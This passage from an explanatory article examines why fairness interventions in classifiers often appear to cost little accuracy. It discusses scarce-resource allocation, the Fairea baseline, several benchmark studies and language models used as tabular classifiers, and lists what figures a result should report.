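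With so few periods, especially the five for El Salvador, the tests could easily miss a real difference. The size of the changes is better evidence. In an initial experiment on the Johnson County data, the intervention lowered precision by an average of 0.06 points across all the models, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points. Precision also stayed nearly the same when Rodolfa and colleagues varied the number of places.

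These losses in precision are small even compared with the models' improvement over a lottery. Choosing the list by lottery would give both groups the same true positive rate on average, with precision equal to the base rate. The models' precision was higher than that by roughly 24 points or more in every problem, so losing one point would remove at most about 4% of the improvement. The low baseline, the fixed number of places and the use of a ratio to measure disparity rule out the main ways in which class imbalance can make the loss from a fairness intervention look small. The housing data are also not very imbalanced, since 43% of buildings have violations.

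Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, suggest that scarce places help explain the result. When far more people need help than can get it, many different lists of k people have similarly high precision. Suppose the last people selected from one group have a 50% chance of needing help, and the first people left out of the other group have a 48% chance. Moving 60 of 500 places from the first group to the second then loses 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 correct selections, or about 0.2 percentage points of precision. The 60 people who lose their places are still worse off, which precision does not measure.

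Rodolfa and colleagues expect fairness adjustments to reduce accuracy more when a model predicts much less well for one group than for another, or when places are less scarce. With more places, the threshold is at a lower score, and equalising the groups may take larger changes. Their results cover only equal opportunity. They present the four problems as counterexamples to the assumption that fairness must greatly reduce accuracy, not as proof that the loss is always small.

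How much precision is lost also depends on the method used to reduce disparities. On the same four problems, Lamba and colleagues tried choosing among existing models by their disparity, without adjusting any thresholds. For the school projects, removing the disparity this way lost nearly half of the precision. In Johnson County, the chosen models still had an average disparity ratio of 1.27 after a large loss of precision. A method that enforced equal opportunity during training did little to reduce disparities in three of the problems and made them worse in the fourth. That method equalises the groups at the model's default decision boundary, but the list of k people ends at a much higher score.

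## Comparing interventions with simple baselines

Replacing a random share of a model's predictions with the majority label narrows the gap between groups and moves accuracy towards that of always predicting the majority label, in proportion to the share replaced. This is easy to do, so a useful intervention should do better. Hort, Zhang and colleagues based their benchmarking method, Fairea, on this idea and presented it at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE in 2021.

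### How Fairea works

1. Train a model without a fairness intervention, and measure its accuracy and disparity.
2. Replace a random 10% of its predictions with the majority label, then 20%, and so on up to 100%.
3. Plot accuracy against disparity at each step, averaged over many runs, and join the points. This line is the baseline.
4. Plot the intervention on the same chart, and see which of five regions it falls in.

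In the earlier Adult example, random replacement halved a 12-point gap in selection rates and lowered accuracy from 85% to 80.1%. The last column gives an invented result for each region, starting from the same model.

| Region | Accuracy | Disparity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | rises | falls | 86%, gap of 6 points |
| Good trade-off | falls, but stays above the baseline | falls | 83%, gap of 6 points |
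| Poor trade-off | falls below the baseline | falls | 78%, gap of 6 points |
| Inverted | rises | rises | 86%, gap of 15 points |
| Lose-lose | falls | rises | 83%, gap of 15 points |

Fairea also scores results in the good region by the area between the intervention's point and the line. In the example, the intervention is 2.9 points more accurate than random replacement at the same gap, and its gap is about 3.6 points smaller at the same accuracy. These differences are the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle with an area of about 5. The largest possible area is half the headroom times the original gap, so raw areas tend to be smaller on imbalanced data. Hort's *Fairea* code repository includes a function for normalising the scores.

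The repository also has results for three rules that replace predictions with always 0, always 1 or a random label. All three remove the disparity once they have replaced every prediction, but their final accuracies differ. On Adult, predicting "low income" (0) for everyone is 75.2% accurate, random labels are about 50% accurate, and predicting "high income" (1) for everyone is 24.8% accurate, so only the always-0 rule is a demanding baseline for accuracy.

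### Why imbalance makes the baseline harder to beat

The baseline loses accuracy slowly when headroom is small. If Adult's majority share were 84% instead of 75.2%, random replacement would halve the gap while keeping accuracy at 84.5%. The intervention with 83% accuracy and a gap of six points would then move from the good region to the poor one, even though its results had not changed.

Some unconstrained models, including the networks that Dasu and colleagues trained, are less accurate than always predicting the majority class. On MEPS, replacing a random half of the original network's predictions with the majority class would raise accuracy from 78.8% to about 81% and halve the disparity, which Fairea would count as win-win. *Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off* (2023) judges interventions by how often they land in the win-win region, but this count means little unless the original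 model beats majority-class prediction.

The slope of the baseline's line depends on the performance measure. Every constant prediction has a balanced accuracy of 50%, so on imbalanced data the baseline usually loses balanced accuracy faster than accuracy. In Žliobaitė's experiment on Adult, relabelling part of the training data reduced the gap in selection rates by about 60%. Random replacement would lose about six points of accuracy and 16 points of balanced accuracy for the same reduction. Relabelling lost 1.4 points of accuracy and 0.6 points of balanced accuracy, so it beats the baseline on both measures, but by a much wider margin on balanced accuracy.

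Fairea doesn't work with every measure. Replacing predictions with the majority label raises recall for the majority class, so on that measure the baseline improves as the disparity shrinks. Chen and colleagues therefore used Fairea only with measures that cover both classes. They also found that Fairea fails when disparity is measured as the gap in error rates between groups. Predicting the same label for everyone does not equalise error rates when base rates differ, so replacing more predictions can widen that gap.

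### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

Chen and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind. They applied 17 interventions to eight tasks from the Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank and MEPS datasets, using seven types of model and 50 random splits of the data. They measured performance with 11 metrics: accuracy, the Matthews correlation, and precision, recall and F1 for each class and averaged over both.

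On average, performance fell significantly in 53% of the combinations of method, task and model. The share ranged from 42% to 66% across the 11 measures, and was highest for accuracy. Accuracy can still make losses in performance look small, because a statistically significant drop need not be large. Chen and colleagues call an effect large when it is at least 0.8 times the typical variation between runs. Bank's test sets hold about 9,100 people, so accuracy varies by about 0.3 percentage points between splits by chance, and a drop of 0.3 points could count as a large effect.

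On average, fairness improved significantly in 46% of combinations. The interventions narrowed the gap in selection rates in 59% of combinations and the gap in true positive rates in 52%, but they narrowed the gap in error rates in only 24%.

The choice of measure also changes which methods look best. The table gives average ranks among the 17 methods, where 1 is best. Balanced accuracy is what Chen and colleagues call macro-recall.

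| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairway: removes ambiguous training data and tunes for both goals | 2 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Reweighting | 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Reject option, tuned for equal opportunity: changes uncertain predictions | 11 | 2 | 11 | 8 |
| Learned fair representations | 14 | 16 | 2 | 15 |

The reject-option method ranks near the top on balanced accuracy but in the lower half on accuracy. Across all the interventions, changes in accuracy and in balanced accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.27, so a small drop in one is weak evidence of a small drop in the other.

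Learned fair representations did very well on the gap in selection rates but very badly on balanced accuracy and the gap in error rates. Constant prediction would produce the same pattern, and Yalcin and colleagues found that this method flagged nobody in the bank-account data. Ranks alone can't show whether the method also made constant predictions here, but selection rates would.

The share of results that beat the Fairea baseline, by landing in the win-win or good region, depended heavily on the method. It was 77% for reweighting and 13% for one version of calibrated equalized odds, a post-processing method. The share also depended on the measures. The lowest, 42%, came from pairing accuracy with the average gap in true and false positive rates. The paper reports 59% for balanced accuracy paired with the gap in selection rates, but gives the difference between these two shares as 12%,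 which would make the higher one 54%. Overall, 25% of results were lose-lose.

Chen and colleagues report better trade-offs on COMPAS, the most balanced dataset, and the worst on Bank, the most imbalanced. (Their discussion gives Bank's majority share as 82.8%, but their table of datasets gives 87.3%.) They conclude that existing methods do worse on imbalanced data. Part of the difference could come from the baseline, since the same loss of accuracy is more likely to fall below it when headroom is small. But class balance can't explain all the variation, because on Adult 15% of results were poor trade-offs when the groups were men and women and 8% when the groups were racial, with the same labels and the same floor.

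### Post-processing the most accurate model

Fairea sets a low standard. Cruz and Hardt compare interventions with a much stronger baseline, the most accurate model available with a separate threshold for each group. They argue that two errors led earlier studies to underrate this approach.

One error, mentioned earlier, is to compare methods that start from different models, so a new method may win only because its underlying model predicts better. The other error is to compare methods that leave different amounts of disparity. Researchers usually apply post-processing until the error rates are exactly equal, while many other methods leave some gap. Suppose a new method is 80% accurate with a five-point gap in error rates, and post-processing is 79% accurate with no gap. Post-processing might also reach 80% if it were allowed to leave a five-point gap.

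Cruz and Hardt corrected both errors. They trained 1,000 models on each dataset, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of model type and fairness method. They removed the effect of any fairness constraint by unprocessing every model, picked the most accurate one on validation data, and post-processed it to each level of equalized-odds disparity in steps of one point. Across 11 experiments and 11,000 models, the post-processed versions matched or beat every other model on test data, within the margin of error.

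On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate starting model came from a fairness method, so these methods can still help by producing better scores. The comparison covers only tabular data and equalized odds. Group-specific thresholds also require the decision-maker to use group membership, which may be illegal.

Narla found much larger losses from post-processing, but used a tool that maximised balanced accuracy and chose its thresholds on the same records used to train the model. Random forests fit their training records almost perfectly, so those thresholds worked badly on new people. On a small dataset of school students, post-processing widened a random forest's gap in selection rates from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When Narla chose the thresholds on held-out records instead, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

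Cruz and Hardt don't mention a point or line for constant prediction in their text or captions, but readers can add an approximate one from the majority-class shares that Ding and colleagues report. On ACSMobility, the best model is 77.0% accurate and always predicting the majority class is about 73.6% accurate, so the whole trade-off fits within about 3.4 percentage points. The corresponding range on ACSPublicCoverage is about 10.6 percentage points.

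Cruz and Hardt also repeated the experiment with only White and Black people. On ACSMobility and ACSEmployment, the most accurate model had a disparity below one point without any intervention. On ACSMobility, this might be because the model mostly predicts the majority label. That doesn't explain the result on ACSEmployment, where the classes are nearly balanced and the model is far more accurate than the majority-class baseline. Some tasks have little disparity to remove, and Cruz and Hardt advise against using these two-group versions as benchmarks.

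### Interventions that change almost nothing

An intervention can also reduce accuracy only slightly because it barely changes the model. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) present FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets, in *Bias Begins with Data*. They combined each dataset with different sensitive attributes to create 136 scenarios. They then ran seven interventions and an ordinary logistic regression on each scenario with five random splits, producing 5,440 models. The datasets are not all independent, since they include four versions each of Bank and German Credit.

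Simson and colleagues measured performance with balanced accuracy and F1, so predicting a common negative label for everyone would score badly. Many interventions still changed both the performance and fairness scores by no more than 0.01. They describe these as cases where popular methods are ineffective, but some may be scenarios with almost no disparity at the start, where even a perfect intervention could change little.

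When the changes were larger, better fairness often came with worse performance. Learned fair representations sometimes failed because the labels collapsed during rebalancing. Simson and colleagues recorded these failures as errors, which is safer than reporting a fairness gap of zero for a model that gives everyone the same label.

They then trained random forests to predict, from a dataset's properties, how much each intervention would change the disparity. How well the other features predict the sensitive attribute was influential for all the interventions. Differences in base rates mattered a great deal for some methods and hardly at all for others. Class balance is therefore only one of several properties to check when an intervention seems to reduce accuracy very little.

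### Language models as classifiers

Researchers have begun to use language models for the same prediction tasks. They turn each table row into sentences, add labelled examples, and prompt the model for a prediction. Fairness methods for this approach choose or alter the examples. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight of these methods, using GPT-4o-mini, with eight interventions for conventional models.

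On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, the language-model methods averaged 78.5% accuracy and the conventional ones 83.4%. Always predicting the majority class gives 75.2%, so the conventional methods' gain over that baseline was about two and a half times as large. One language-model method, which deliberately flips the labels of some examples, was only 70.3% accurate, below the baseline.

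In a dataset of credit card customers, about 78% did not default, so predicting no default for everyone would be about 78% accurate. The language-model methods averaged 66.9% accuracy when the groups were men and women, about 11 points lower. But their balanced accuracy was 62.6%, close to the 63.7% of the conventional methods. Accuracy alone would hide the different kinds of errors the two approaches made. Together, the accuracy and balanced accuracy figures imply that the language-model methods caught about 55% of defaulters and wrongly flagged 30% of other customers, while the conventional methods caught 33% and wrongly flagged 5%.

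Li and colleagues also tested four stronger language models from 2025, including GPT-5, on the Adult dataset. Conventional methods were still significantly better in 82% of comparisons, though newer models may do better.

Earlier studies had reported more favourable results for language models, often on test sets with equal numbers of people in every combination of group and label. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) builds one such test set from German Credit. Like the rebalanced Adult test set described earlier, it lowers the accuracy of constant prediction to 50% but also gives men and women the same base rate.

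Li and colleagues tested the same methods on two samples of 512 people from Adult, one chosen at random and the other with equal numbers from each combination of sex and income. The average gap in selection rates was 138% larger in the random sample than in the balanced one, and the gap in true positive rates was 50% larger. The increase in the true positive rate gap is harder to explain, because changing the mix of labels doesn't change how often a fixed model correctly identifies high earners in each group. Chance may account for some of it, since a random sample of 512 would include only about 19 high-earning women, compared with 128 in the balanced one. With a true positive rate of 75%, the standard deviation of the gap between men and women would be about 11 percentage points in the random sample and five in the balanced one.

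### What a result should report

Readers can judge a low accuracy cost if the paper also reports:

- the base rate and number of people in each group, which show how large the disparity could be and how precisely the study measured it;
- the accuracy of constant prediction on the test set, which shows how much accuracy the model had to lose;
- each group's selection rate before and after the intervention, which shows whether the gap closed because one group gained or because another lost;
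- each group's true positive rate before and after, which shows whether the model still finds the people it is meant to find.

Very small groups can distort fairness comparisons even when the whole test set is large. Narla's COMPAS test set had 1,235 defendants, but only seven were Asian and one was Native American. Post-processing appeared to widen logistic regression's largest gap in selection rates from 54.5 to 71.4 percentage points across all six racial groups. The gap narrowed from 38.5 to 18.7 points among groups with at least 30 people.

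Benchmarks from 2026 report some of these figures. For two lending datasets, Narla gives the groups' predicted default rates before and after post-processing. FairGround's software calculates base rates for each group automatically. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), which tests fairness methods on synthetic data designed to protect privacy, uses an ordinary model trained on the original data as its baseline. This is the right baseline for measuring a drop in accuracy, but always predicting the same class would add a lower one.

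Researchers should also report these figures for each task. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests models pre-trained on many tables and averages accuracy and fairness over 120 tasks, 24 from each of the five census problems. Based on Ding and colleagues' national figures for gradient boosting, losing all the headroom on ACSMobility would lower average accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with 4.4 points for ACSEmployment.

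The extra figures are useful for judging one of the language-model methods in Li and colleagues' study, which groups similar training examples and then searches for a set that balances accuracy and fairness. The table compares this method with GPT-4o-mini without any examples on the Adult dataset, where 31.2% of men and 11.4% of women have high incomes. The selection rates and true positive rates are calculated from the published scores and Adult's base rates.

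| | No examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (constant prediction: 75.2%) | 76.8% | 81.7% |
| Balanced accuracy (constant prediction: 50%) | 76.5% | 66.3% |
| Gap in selection rates | 26.2 points | 8.8 points |
| Selection rate for men | 45% | 14% |
| Selection rate for women | 18% | 5% |
| True positive rate, men and women together | 76% | 36% |

Fairea would classify this result as win-win on accuracy and the gap in selection rates. On balanced accuracy it is a good trade-off, since random replacement would score about 59% at the same gap. But the gap narrowed because the model selected far fewer people. It stayed at about half of the largest gap possible at each selection rate. The gap in true positive rates shrank from 17.9 to 2.8 points, but the share of high earners the model found also fell, from three-quarters to about a third. Women's selection rate fell from above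 their base rate to less than half of it.
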